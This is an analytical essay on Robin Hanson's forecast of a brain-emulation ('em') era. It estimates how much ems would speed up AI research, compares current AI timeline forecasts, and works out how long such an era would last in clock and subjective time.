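Evidence from AI companies suggests that ideas and computing both matter a great deal. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in models' abilities. Anthropic trained most of the models it released in 2026 with less computing power than outsiders had assumed. This lends some support to the commenter's argument, since em researchers would supply better algorithms. But Kaplan also calls computing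 "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find those algorithms.

Hanson had drawn a similar conclusion from older evidence. He notes in his book that algorithms have tended to improve about as fast as hardware has become cheaper, and infers that better hardware makes better algorithms possible. McCluskey gives this inference less than an even chance of being right, since something else could have driven both trends. Hanson's only source for the claim, a 2013 report by Katja Grace, doesn't discuss whether one causes the other.

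The exponents 0.55 and 0.45 are also rough guesses. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, ask how much a million AIs, each better than the best human researchers, would speed up AI progress. They conclude that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve on them. An AI company could, for instance, give some of its research teams twice the computing power and others twice the staff, then compare what they discover, but nobody outside the companies can run that test at a useful scale.

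The formula also rests on the optimistic assumption that enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of computing. The waiting-time formula instead limits the acceleration, however much labour is added. For a 1,200-fold increase in thinking speed, the first formula gives a 49-fold acceleration, while the waiting-time formula, with 10% waiting, gives tenfold. The waiting-time formula seems the safer guide for very fast ems, because a team that thinks 1,200 times faster than its computers were built for will spend much of its time waiting for new results.

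A reasonable central estimate is therefore that the illustrative ems would speed up AI research tenfold. The speedup could be as low as twofold if half of the time is unavoidable waiting, or about fiftyfold if extra thought can replace most experiments. Money for researchers is unlikely to limit it, since 1% of present world output would buy about 137 million researcher-years every year at $8,760 each.

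The estimate compares ems with human researchers working without AI, a baseline that is already out of date. Epoch AI has divided the research done at a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. The ratings are the group's own judgement, but they suggest where ems would be useful. Ems would add little to tasks that AI agents already do well and more cheaply. They would contribute on tasks with low ratings, and the more of those AI takes over before the first em starts work, the less ems will speed up research.

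## Estimating when AI would displace emulations

Hanson estimates how long ems would keep their jobs by counting doublings of the economy instead of years. He argues on Overcoming Bias that the economy now grows mainly through innovation, so it doubles only when people's abilities have doubled on average across all its sectors. If AI keeps pace with other fields, it should advance by about the same amount in each doubling, whether a doubling takes fifteen years or a month.

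Hanson expected a typical branch of AI to take two to four centuries to reach human level at past rates of progress. An economy that doubles every fifteen years doubles twenty times in three centuries. If ems arrive when AI is halfway to human level, ten doublings remain, and an economy that doubles every month completes them in ten months.

His method amounts to a short formula:

D = (R/15) × (c/s)

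D is the number of doublings between cheap ems and general AI. R is the number of years of AI progress remaining when ems arrive, measured at the pace before ems. s is how much ems speed up AI compared with other fields, and c is the number of economic doublings for each doubling of ability. In the basic estimate, c and s are both 1.

Hanson tries a value of two for both s and c. Engineers might get ideas for AI by inspecting ems' brains, but he doubts that this would double AI's pace relative to other fields, so he treats s = 2 as an upper limit. c works in the other direction, because an em economy can grow by making more computers and ems without inventing anything. If half of its growth comes from this copying, c is 2. He also expects slower progress in hardware to hold AI back.

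| Assumption | Doublings left | If the economy doubles monthly | If it doubles every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic estimate | 10 | 10 months | 15 years |
| Studying ems doubles AI's relative pace | 5 | 5 months | 7.5 years |
| Half of growth is copying | 20 | 20 months | 30 years |
| Both | 10 | 10 months | 15 years |

"Halfway" is a rough estimate. In his book, Hanson expects ems in roughly a century, which would leave 100 to 300 years of AI progress, or about 7 to 20 doublings.

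The monthly column is hard to reconcile with the limits on research. It requires 150 years of AI progress in ten months, a 180-fold speedup, but em researchers would probably manage about tenfold because they have to wait for experiments. At that rate, 150 years of progress would take 15 years, which agrees with the 18-month column. An economy could still double monthly if nearly all its growth came from copying, but general AI would then be 180 doublings away, and after about 13 doublings the economy would need all the sunlight reaching the Earth.

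### The survey behind the three centuries

Hanson got his figure by asking experienced AI researchers he met how far their own subfield had come in the past twenty years. They typically said it had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human ability. If progress continued at that rate, covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

Scott Alexander objects on Slate Star Codex that Hanson set aside published surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, who generally expected human-level AI in less than 50 years. He also sees a double standard, because Hanson's estimate of a century for ems relied on articles by a few hopeful futurists and, as far as Alexander could tell, Hanson had not asked a single neuroscientist. If the surveys were right about AI and Hanson was right about ems, AI would arrive half a century before ems and there would be no em era.

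McCluskey has more sympathy for Hanson's approach. In *AGI Timelines*, he points out that asking about past progress gives an "outside view", a forecast based on a track record instead of the details of the case, and that forecasters who neglect it make large errors. After consulting the work of Philip Tetlock and Nate Silver, two writers on forecasting, he concluded that it was a mistake to choose between the two approaches, since good forecasters use several.

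McCluskey was less happy with Hanson's use of the typical subfield. The typical subfield is a sensible guide if AI needs every subfield to succeed, but a poor one if a single successful method makes the others obsolete. Neural networks were already displacing genetic algorithms, which improve programs by mutation and selection. Even granting Hanson's assumptions about ems, McCluskey gave him about a 15% chance of being basically right about when general AI would arrive.

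Developments over the following decade supported McCluskey's view. Large neural networks trained mostly on text now translate, write programs and prove theorems, tasks that separate subfields used to tackle with separate methods. A translation researcher could have described the previous twenty years quite accurately without foreseeing this.

Hanson's extrapolation also assumed that progress is steady. A subfield that has covered 10% of the distance in twenty years needs another 180 years at a constant pace, but only 33 if the total distance covered doubles every decade. According to McCluskey, Hanson's experts disagreed about whether progress was steady, speeding up or slowing down. One reader has since commented under Hanson's post that it is "past time" to admit the post has aged badly.

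### Replacing the three centuries with current forecasts

Some recent forecasts put general AI too close for Hanson's method to be a useful measure. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Such AI is close to general AI as defined here, although their definition doesn't require it to be cheap.

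Their main evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they infer that AI is already speeding up the company's progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. They then extended several trends to estimate when a company would prefer AI researchers to the best human ones. The trend in AI's judgement about which research to pursue pointed to July or September 2027, depending on whether they allowed for uncertainty in the model's settings. The trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do pointed to late 2027, and staff reports of their own productivity pointed to mid-2028.

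Much of the evidence for these dates comes from one company, which makes their agreement less convincing. METR would not be surprised if the company's true overall acceleration were anywhere between 1.3-fold and threefold. Extra computing power may also account for much of that acceleration, as Tadepalli argued.

Other forecasters read the same evidence similarly. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judges that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. Extending the trend naively, with each speedup feeding the next, gives superintelligence within a year. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but that many people remain sceptical.

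Longer forecasts are still common. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) said 2047. The institute polled them in April and May, before METR's report. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a 2025 conversation, the researcher Ege Erdil guesses that it will take about 30 years or more for economic growth to exceed 5% a year for a couple of years running.

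The next table applies Hanson's formula to these dates, with c and s both set to 1, as if cheap ems went on sale at the end of 2026.

| Date of general AI | Years away | Doublings | Em era if the economy doubles monthly | Em era if it doubles every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | 2 | 0.13 | 4 days | 10 weeks |
| 2034 (Astral Codex Ten, even odds) | 7 | 0.47 | 2 weeks | 8 months |
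| 2047 (median superforecaster) | 20 | 1.3 | 6 weeks | 2 years |
| 2050 (median expert) | 23 | 1.5 | 7 weeks | 2.3 years |
| Hanson's three centuries | 300 | 20 | 20 months | 30 years |

Four days is too short to count as an em era. If the economy doubles every month, it grows by only about 10% in four days, so factories could not build enough computers for ems to take over most paid work.

The four-day figure also shows a weakness in the method, which shrinks two years of AI research to four days by assuming that AI research speeds up as much as the economy. AI companies could not finish even one large training run that fast. If ems speed up AI research tenfold, the two years become about ten weeks, however fast the economy doubles. If they don't speed it up at all, the research still takes two years, and an economy able to double monthly could do so up to 24 times in that period. A forecaster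 who expects AI soon should therefore estimate the remaining research time directly and use doublings only as a check.

Forecasts of AI change quickly, so any single date should be treated with caution. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one author's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" and two months later called them "alien tools". Such changes hardly matter for the em forecast, though, because eighteen months is only a tenth of a doubling, and every date in the table except Hanson's leaves time for fewer than two doublings.

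A market could supply a better estimate than any of these forecasters. In Overcoming Bias' *Robots took most jobs insurance*, Hanson proposes splitting a fund of shares, bonds and property into two claims, one that pays out if machines suddenly take most jobs by a certain date and one that pays out if they don't. The trigger could be, for example, labour force participation falling from above 35% to below 10% within ten years. Workers would buy the first claim as insurance, which would cost roughly $300 a year for someone earning $30,000 who faces a 1% yearly risk. If that claim sold for 5% of the fund's price, it would imply a chance of about 5%, and claims with different dates would show when investors expected the event. The price would also reflect how much people valued having money in such a world, so it would only approximate a probability. To be useful here, the contract would have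 to distinguish jobs lost to designed AI from jobs lost to ems.

### Which is likely to come first

Ems do not exist, and general AI may well arrive before they do. In that case there is no em era to measure.

Cheap ems need several advances, any of which could take decades. The Allen Institute's article predicts that emulating a human brain will take a few decades, and ems could then compete for jobs only if the hardware to run them were cheap enough. The formula gives a negative number of doublings whenever general AI arrives before cheap ems. If general AI arrived in 2050 and ems became cheap in 2056, thirty years from now, the result would be minus 0.4 doublings.

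Astral Codex Ten's figures give a one in four chance that AI still can't do 90% of knowledge-work jobs in 2045. Developing cheap ems by then would be very fast, and even if it were certain, they would have only a one in four chance of arriving before AI that can do those jobs. Ems ready in 2050 would have roughly even odds on the forecasting institute's figures, but nothing suggests they will be ready by then. The chance of an em era is probably well below a quarter, and lower still on the November forecasts.

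Slate Star Codex gives a historical reason to expect AI before emulations. Engineers built cars without copying muscles, and aeroplanes without flapping wings, because even slavish imitation of biology is hard. The post adds that AI programs could beat chess grandmasters while researchers were still struggling to make a simulated worm wriggle. A commenter on Overcoming Bias argued that software should stay ahead, because computers running ordinary software already surround us while detailed emulation of an adult brain "doesn't remotely exist".

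The strongest argument for emulation in 1994 was that nobody would have to understand intelligence to create it. Machine learning now has the same advantage. Developers choose a network's structure, train the network on a lot of data, and get abilities they can't fully explain, without having to scan a brain. *Lena, or the road not taken*, an essay on a short story about an uploaded man, says that 25 years ago a sensible futurist would have bet against both technologies arriving within their lifetime. Of the two, only machine learning has since produced digital intelligence.

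A long halt to AI development could reverse the order. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments stopped companies from training more capable AI for several decades but allowed brain research to continue, perhaps with the help of existing AI, emulation could catch up. But the easiest way to enforce such a halt is to control large collections of chips, which would also limit how many ems anyone could run. Governments that feared powerful AI might also object to a million fast copies of one person.

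### How AI would take work from ems

If ems do come first, AI would displace them task by task, taking over each task once it could do the work acceptably for less money. Ems and AI would run on the same kinds of chips, so cheaper hardware would help both, and the outcome would depend mainly on how much computing each needs for a given task.

An em has to run its whole brain whatever the task. At 10^15 operations per second, the lowest estimate, an em that works two of every three hours uses about 5.4 × 10^18 operations per hour worked. With the same computing, a language model that used 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to produce each word, at two operations per parameter, could write 27 million words. If it made a thousand attempts at every word, it could still write 27,000, far more than an em could type in an hour. At Zanichelli and colleagues' human-scale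 estimate of the computing an em needs, the model could write ten thousand times as many words.

AI is therefore likely to be cheaper than an em wherever it can do the work. Checking its output adds to the cost, and agents that reason at length or call many tools use far more computing than a single draft does. But these added costs would have to be enormous to make AI as expensive as an em, and they keep falling as methods improve. On this view, ems would keep only the tasks that AI does too badly to be worth using at any price.

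#### Hanson's case that ems would keep many jobs

Hanson disagrees in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, also on Overcoming Bias. He observes that new technologies often fail to completely replace old ones. People still walk, build with wood and buy printed books, although asphalt carries nearly all road traffic and air conditioning dominates in hot, rich places. He argues that an old technology survives when the new one's advantage varies widely between uses, relative to its average advantage.

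Mental work is extremely varied, and so are the software and the people that do it. Humans might still lose nearly all of it to software quickly, because their brains hardly improve while computers keep getting better. Ems would also run on computers, so Hanson expects them to win back many tasks that humans had recently lost to software, and then to lose them again slowly.

We can estimate the size of this comeback with made-up numbers. Suppose AI's cost advantage across tasks follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and is within a factor of ten of the average on about two-thirds of tasks. A human costs $30 an hour, and an equally good em costs $1.60.

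| AI's average cost advantage over humans | Share of tasks humans could keep | Share of tasks ems could keep |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 16% | 61% |
| 100 times | 2% | 23% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 4% |
| 10,000 times | 0.003% | 0.3% |

Ems win back a lot of work in the first two rows. In the second row they still would not do most paid work, as this report's definition of the em era requires, but they would meet Hanson's lower threshold. He says his book remains relevant even if ems collect only 10% of world income soon after they appear.

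AI's advantage over humans would grow while ems were becoming affordable, because an em can cost $1.60 an hour only after computing has become much cheaper, and AI gets cheaper with it. On the lowest estimate of what a brain needs, computing has to become ten times cheaper, which moves the comparison down one row. On the human-scale estimate, it has to become 100,000 times cheaper. An AI that only matched human costs on average today would by then be 100,000 times cheaper than a human, and ems would keep about one task in ten thousand. Hanson's comeback therefore requires a brain model that is very cheap to run.

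The bell curve may understate ems' advantage over AI, since it treats every weakness of AI as a matter of cost. Hanson has a theory of why some of these weaknesses could last. Engineers build software from separate modules, which keeps programs small and quick to write but makes the programs decay sooner as people modify them. He argues that the brain is exceptional in its integration and abstraction, and that for a long time it would take unrealistically large investments to make software that matches the brain at what it does best.

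That describes hand-written software better than it describes today's AI. Training adjusts a large neural network as a whole, whereas programmers patch software modules over the years. A company can also train a new network when the old one goes out of date. The investments have proved realistic too, since AI companies now spend billions on a single generation of models. Hanson's theory may still hold for abilities that training on text and software tasks doesn't easily produce, such as the judgement that AI research agents have lacked, but it gives no reason to expect those gaps to last for centuries.

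AI may also not need to do a job the way an em would. A commenter on Hanson's post doubts that ems' social skills would matter in many jobs. Cash machines took over much of bank clerks' work without maintaining relationships with customers as the clerks did. Many engineering jobs, he adds, consist of turning a specification into a design, and friendships aren't much use for that. If employers reorganised their work around AI, an em's resemblance to a human would matter in fewer jobs.

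#### How quickly the change would happen

Hanson thinks AI would take over gradually unless a single team discovered a few insights that let it build a system better than everyone else's at almost everything. He calls that scenario "pretty crazy", because progress in computer science has come in modest steps, much as in other fields.

Displacement can be fast without any such discovery. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026) describes evidence from METR that language models can go from almost never succeeding at a type of task to almost always succeeding within a few years. MIT FutureTech presents its own research as a challenge to that picture, and notes that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. Both patterns are compatible with rapid change across the economy, because AI that improves slowly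 at many tasks at once can become useful at all of them within the same few years.

In the bell-curve example, ems' share of tasks falls from half to a tenth when AI goes from costing the same as ems on average to costing one-nineteenth as much. If AI's relative cost halved with every economic doubling, that would take a little over four doublings. The em era would have ended at the start of this decline, when ems stopped doing most of the work. A forecaster should decide in advance whether the era ends when ems' share of income falls to half, a tenth or some other level, because the choice can change the era's length by several doublings.

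### Hanson's current position

Hanson became more confident in his scenario over time. According to *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, his book gave at least a 5% unconditional chance that its analysis would usefully inform the future. The post raises that to 80% and offers to bet at even odds. The bet starts once ems become as cheap as the median human worker. Hanson wins if, within some number of doublings, there is a period when people pay more than a set share of world income for em work and the book is a useful guide. If general AI arrives first and nobody ever builds cheap ems, the bet never starts, so the 80% is a poor estimate of the chance that ems will arrive before general AI.

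Hanson still expects human-level AI to take a long time. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, an answer to a magazine's questions from the time of GPT-3 and DALL-E, he gives a median date of about 2150 and says he is "pretty sure" that it won't come within thirty years. That date covers AI of any kind, and he thinks emulation is slightly more likely than language models to get there first. Episode notes from the podcast The Cognitive Revolution list full human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years and a pause in innovation lasting several centuries among the topics.

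Hanson's reason is partly personal. In 1983, as a graduate student, he read about impressive AI demonstrations, left for Silicon Valley and spent nine years on AI research, but found that human-level AI was still far off. He says similar demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said it was too early to put much effort into the risks of AI, since people would understand the problem better later.

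Hanson prefers to track AI's share of income. Human workers still earn far more than machines, machines more than computers, and computers more than AI, and he would start to worry about displacement once AI's share became high. This is a good test of whether AI has already replaced workers, but it gives a late warning. If a technology earned a thousandth of world income and its share tripled every year, the share would still be below a tenth after four years but would pass half in less than six.

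Hanson still speaks about ems. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on advanced technologies, lists a recording of a 2026 talk he gave in Puerto Rico under the full title of *The Age of Em*. But the case for expecting ems to arrive first was stronger when AI progress looked slow, and recent evidence has undermined his older estimates of that progress more than any other part of his forecast.

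### If AI makes the first emulation possible

General AI might lead to ems. AI already traces neurons in brain images much faster than people can, and an AI that could do all white-collar work could also design scanners, build cell models and search for the biological details that matter for emulation. A commenter on the LessWrong post *A history of the future 2025 2040* expects uploading to arrive this century if AI and robotics are solved by the 2040s or 2050s. This is a guess, but it seems plausible that AI would come before uploading.

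AI wouldn't remove every delay in developing emulations. Someone would still have to preserve and slice a brain, image the slices with thousands of microscopes, and test models against living tissue. If general AI arrived in 2030 and solved emulation by 2040, emulations would enter a labour market that AI had dominated for ten years.

Those ems would also face higher rents, because the price of hardware depends on how much it could earn its owner in other uses. If AI could make $50 an hour with the computer that one em needs, the em would have to pay at least that much to keep it, so it would need to earn at least $75 per hour worked instead of $1.50. It could find work only in jobs where it produced more than AI did with the same chips.

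Ems might keep some jobs that depend on who the em is or on its being a copy of a human, though few of these jobs would need a million copies. A company might want its founder's judgement, or a family its own doctor, and not accept an AI imitation. Courts and voters might insist that a person make certain decisions, and an em could make them if the law counted it as a person. Researchers would pay to study ems in ways they can't study living brains, with or without the ems' consent. AI developers might also want workers with human values to check what AI systems were doing, though these ems would need AI's help to keep up.

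*Lena, or the road not taken* discusses a story in which emulations drive vehicles, write reports and translate languages. This implies, as the essay notes, that they are either more capable than the AI of their day or cheaper to run. AI systems already do all three jobs. If emulations arrive after general AI, most would probably run because someone wanted to go on living, and would pay for their hardware with savings or family gifts.

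## Converting the length of the em era into subjective time

If ems do arrive before general AI, their era will seem far longer to them than to anyone watching from outside. The conversion is a single multiplication:

subjective years = clock years × k

Hanson's basic estimate of the era's length is ten months, which is 1,000 subjective years for an emulation running at 1,200 times human speed. If general AI is due at the end of 2028, his method gives an era of four days, or about 13 subjective years at the same speed.

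Hanson more often puts the length of the em era at a year or two. *Introduction* adds that this may seem like several millennia to typical ems, and he concludes that whole civilisations could come and go before AI displaced ems. At his typical em speed of about 1,000 times human speed, a year or two gives only one or two millennia, so "several" would require a longer era or faster ems.

The typical speed is uncertain and would change during the era. In *Variations*, a later chapter of his book, Hanson expects the first ems to run near human speed and most ems then to move to a common speed within a factor of four of 1,000 times human speed. Ten months could therefore contain about 200 to 3,300 subjective years. He also thinks typical speeds may fall slowly as cities grow and signals take longer to cross them. A forecaster should multiply each stretch of clock time by its typical speed and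 add the results. If ems ran at human speed for the first two months and at 1,200 times human speed for the other eight, the total would be about 800 subjective years.

Errors in the clock length can matter even more. Suppose that general AI is two years away at the present pace of research when cheap ems arrive, and that the economy doubles monthly:

| How much ems speed up AI research | Clock length of the era | Subjective length at k = 1,200 |
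|---|---|---|
| 180-fold, as much as the economy | 4 days | 13 years |
| Tenfold | 10 weeks | 240 years |
| Not at all | 2 years | 2,400 years |

Tenfold is the most plausible of these because em researchers would have to wait for experiments. Even then, a one-week error in the clock length changes the subjective length by 23 years.

If employers choose a speed that fits a century-long career into one doubling of the economy, every doubling contains 100 subjective years, however long it takes. Ten doublings take ten months if the economy doubles monthly and fifteen years if it doubles every 18 months, but they contain 1,000 subjective years either way. Humans have eighteen times as long to react in the slower economy.

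### What would change in ten months

The 1,000 years measure how much thinking a continuously running em could do. Culture may change as fast as ems think, but technology depends more on economic growth, and buildings, living things and human politics still change at their usual pace in calendar time.

If language and habits change with experience, typical ems would change as much in the ten months as English speakers have since 1026. Few people can now read the English of that time without training. Ems one standard speed lower, at k = 150, would have had 125 subjective years to change. Hanson expects ems of different speeds to have different cultures, and this difference in subjective time would be one cause.

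Em culture would probably change less than human culture does in the same subjective time, though. Hanson expects ems to record their lives. He also expects them to have very few children, and young people drive much of the change in human languages. Employers would also keep restarting workers from saved files. An accountant restored from a month-old file would talk as people did a subjective century ago, and if her clan has a million members, a large part of the city would talk that way too.

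Output doubles ten times in ten months, growing about 1,000-fold. Much of that growth would come from making more ems and computers rather than from new technology. If research goes ten times faster than now, the ten months bring only about eight years of progress. The economy might then be vastly bigger but still use mostly familiar machines.

Construction and biology would seem very slow to ems. Concrete normally takes 28 days to reach its rated strength, which is 92 years to an em at k = 1,200. A human pregnancy that begins in the first week of the era ends about 900 subjective years later. A spacecraft takes about seven months to reach Mars, or 700 subjective years, and Hanson says the whole era takes place on Earth because such trips are so slow. Even a factory built in two weeks takes 46 subjective years, and the em who ordered it may have to leave it to a younger copy to run.

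Human law and politics would hardly have begun to respond by the end of the em era. Ten months is shorter than the term of nearly any parliament, and it might include one annual budget. A 90-day public consultation would last almost 300 subjective years. A twenty-year patent would run for 24,000 subjective years, or 240 economic doublings, so in practice it would never expire. Ems could run their own courts as fast as they liked, but a case that needed a human judge or witness would have to wait.

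### Why growth would seem slow to fast ems

An em that runs fast enough sees less economic change per year of its life than people do now. With time in years, the growth rate it experiences is:

growth per subjective year = 0.693 ÷ (k × doubling time)

The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Today, with k = 1 and a doubling time of fifteen years, the formula gives 4.6% a year. With k = 1,200 and monthly doubling, it gives 0.7%.

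| Speed factor | Subjective time per doubling | Growth per subjective year | Closest period in human history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 month | 832% | None |
| 150 | 12.5 years | 5.5% | The present |
| 1,200 | 100 years | 0.7% | About 1750 |
| 9,600 | 800 years | 0.09% | The farming era |
| 1,000,000 | 83,000 years | 0.0008% | Hunting and gathering |

The historical comparisons come from *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), which fits a series of steady growth rates to estimates of world output since two million BC. World output was doubling about once a century in 1750, when the industrial revolution had barely started.

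In the monthly economy, an em at k = 180 experiences growth at the same rate as we do. Slower ems see faster change, and Hanson expects those running well below 1,000 times human speed to find their jobs changing before their careers end. A human would see the economy grow as much in a month as a typical em does in a lifetime.

Even 0.7% overstates how much a typical em's life would improve. Most of the growth would go into running more ems, so each would still earn close to subsistence, and a worker would mainly notice that her city's population had doubled over her career. Saving would also seem less rewarding because, as Hanson pointed out in 1994, interest rates would look smaller to fast uploads. If savings grow with the economy, $1,000 set aside at the start of a fifty-year career becomes only about $1,400 by the end.

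Recessions might also be long in subjective time. In *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson notes that ice ages, the rise and fall of empires, and modern business cycles each lasted about a third of the time the economy of their era took to double. If the pattern continued, an em economy would have a cycle of about a week, which is 23 subjective years at k = 1,200. An em might spend its first decade of work in a boom and its second in a slump. Hanson calls the inference weak, and it rests on only three cases, but a forecast of steady growth at 0.7% per subjective year is probably too smooth.

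### Misreading the subjective total

Eight billion people together live through eight billion years of experience in each calendar year, but history advances by only one year. The same distinction applies to copies of an em. A million ems at k = 1,200 accumulate 100 million subjective years in a month, but their society has only 100 years in which one event can lead to another. The larger number is useful for counting work, such as researcher-years or contracts drafted, but how far a language could drift or how many generations of leaders a government could have depends on the 100 years.

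Another mistake is to apply the fastest ems' speed to all ems. At a million times human speed, ten months would be 833,000 subjective years, but only a few isolated groups would run that fast. Grace writes that some ems would live whole lifetimes while others were getting started on one thought. At Hanson's middle estimate for the slowest ems, a ten-billionth of human speed, the ten months would feel like less than three milliseconds, so these ems would in effect skip the era.

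History doesn't support a simple conversion from years of experience to years of invention. By Hanson's estimates, world output doubled only about nine times in the two million years before farming took over, whereas a thousand years of farming typically brought about one doubling. A review published with Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson on The Age of Em* (2016) nonetheless has most ems experience a thousand years in two calendar years, and supposes that a thousand years' worth of social development comes with it.

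Hunter-gatherers are admittedly a poor comparison for a city of trained scientists with perfect records. In mathematics, law or software design, where the work is mostly thinking, such scientists might achieve a great deal in a thousand subjective years. But by the waiting-time formula, a field in which just 1% of the time is unavoidable waiting would advance by only about 77 years in ten months.

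Hanson does expect some major inventions. In the same post on the post-em era, he observes that each earlier era produced, around its middle, a linked pair of advances in calculation and communication: reasoning and language, then mathematics and writing, then computers and electronic communication. For ems he suggests a better language for expressing brain states, or markets in which people pool their beliefs by betting on many related questions at once. Fast ems could plausibly develop these, since neither would need much laboratory work. But the earlier advances he lists did not speed up economic growth at the time.

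### Whether minds would stay able to learn for centuries

Nobody knows how long a human mind can go on learning, because no brain has lasted much beyond 120 years. Some of the decline in old age comes from dying cells and hardening arteries, which an em would not have. Hanson thinks another part comes from experience itself, because brains, like old software and other complex systems that adapt to particular surroundings, become harder to change.

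Hanson's estimates of how long an em can work before its mind declines have varied. In 1994 he wrote that uploads might go mad or gradually lose the ability to learn after a few hundred or a thousand subjective years, far longer than the one-century career behind his estimate of ems' typical speed. In *The Age of Em*, ems do their best work at some age between 50 and a few centuries. These are guesses by analogy. The first emulated animals would provide better evidence, since researchers could run an emulated mouse for many times a mouse's natural lifespan and see whether it still learned new mazes.

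The labour market could cope with early mental ageing. An employer who finds that ems become rigid at 150 can retrain a copy saved at 50, which is cheap for a large clan.

Early ageing would matter more for the idea of a thousand-year civilisation. With century-long careers, there would be ten generations of workers in ten months, and no working em at the end would have lived through the beginning. If minds lasted 300 years, there would be only three or four generations, and founders could hold power for far longer than the first king of any human dynasty. Frequent restarts from saved files would make the society even younger, and every worker in the thousandth year might remember a human childhood and no more than a century or two of life since. Humans who had known the original person would remember the founding of the em world from ten months earlier.

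### Whether faster running means more felt time

The speed factor measures brain activity, but more brain activity per hour may not make an hour of pain or pleasure matter more. *Welfare and Felt Duration* (Mogensen, 2025) argues that how long a pain feels doesn't in itself affect how bad it is. On one theory, time feels slow when thoughts run fast compared with the events a person perceives. Mogensen sees no reason why that alone should make pain worse, and an em at k = 1,200 wouldn't notice time dragging anyway, since its thoughts and virtual surroundings would speed up together. On another theory, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and more frames feel longer. Extra frames could make pain worse by filling unconscious gaps between bursts of it. But if each burst lasts x milliseconds and each gap y, closing the gaps makes the pain at most 1 + y/x times worse. If bursts and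 gaps are equally long, that is twofold, far less than 1,200-fold. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that if one of two identical brains runs twice as fast for half as long, their experiences should have equal value. Mogensen replied that he had shown only that one argument for this view, based on the theory of computation, is bad. In *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, he gives a 10 to 30% chance that differences between animals in the rate of experience matter morally, where an earlier researcher had given 70%. I find the reader's example hard to dismiss, and Mogensen offers a challenge rather than a proof. Wages and output don't depend on the answer, but estimates of how much good or harm an em era would do could change a thousandfold.

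### What humans could still decide

Humans would have to make most of their important decisions before the era began. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson warns that the change, once it started, could be over within five years, so people should prepare without waiting for clear signs. He wants everyone to have assets or insurance, and governments to be ready to relax regulations quickly so that ems develop nearby. He also suggests teaching children to be willing to emigrate to the new civilisation.

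The advice about regulation assumes the goal is for the em economy to grow quickly. Someone who wants limits on copying, or rights for copies, needs those laws in force before the em era begins, because a parliament that started debating them in the first month might not finish until the era was over. The laws would also have to work without frequent amendment, for instance by setting pensions as a share of output instead of in dollars.

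During the era, humans could still choose broad goals if they had ems to work out the details. A minister could leave a question with an em adviser at bedtime and have the answer eight hours later, after 400 subjective days of work. Ten months would allow about 300 of these nights. The minister could decide how much to spend on pensions, which land to keep free of em cities, or whether to permit work on general AI. But she couldn't check 400 days of analysis herself each morning, so she would need other ems to look for mistakes, and some reason to trust them. Her advisers would also wait more than three subjective years between one morning's instructions and the next.

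Humans would at first also own the power stations and chip factories, and could threaten to shut them down. This control would be crude, because a shutdown would stop friendly ems along with hostile ones and wipe out the investments that humans lived on. It would also be slow, since ems at k = 1,200 would have twenty subjective hours to prepare for every minute that officials spent discussing it.

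In a four-day era, humans would have almost no time to decide anything, and in a ten-week era a government might pass one emergency law. If the economy instead doubled every 18 months, ten doublings would give humans fifteen years, enough for three or four elections and a treaty negotiated at the usual pace.
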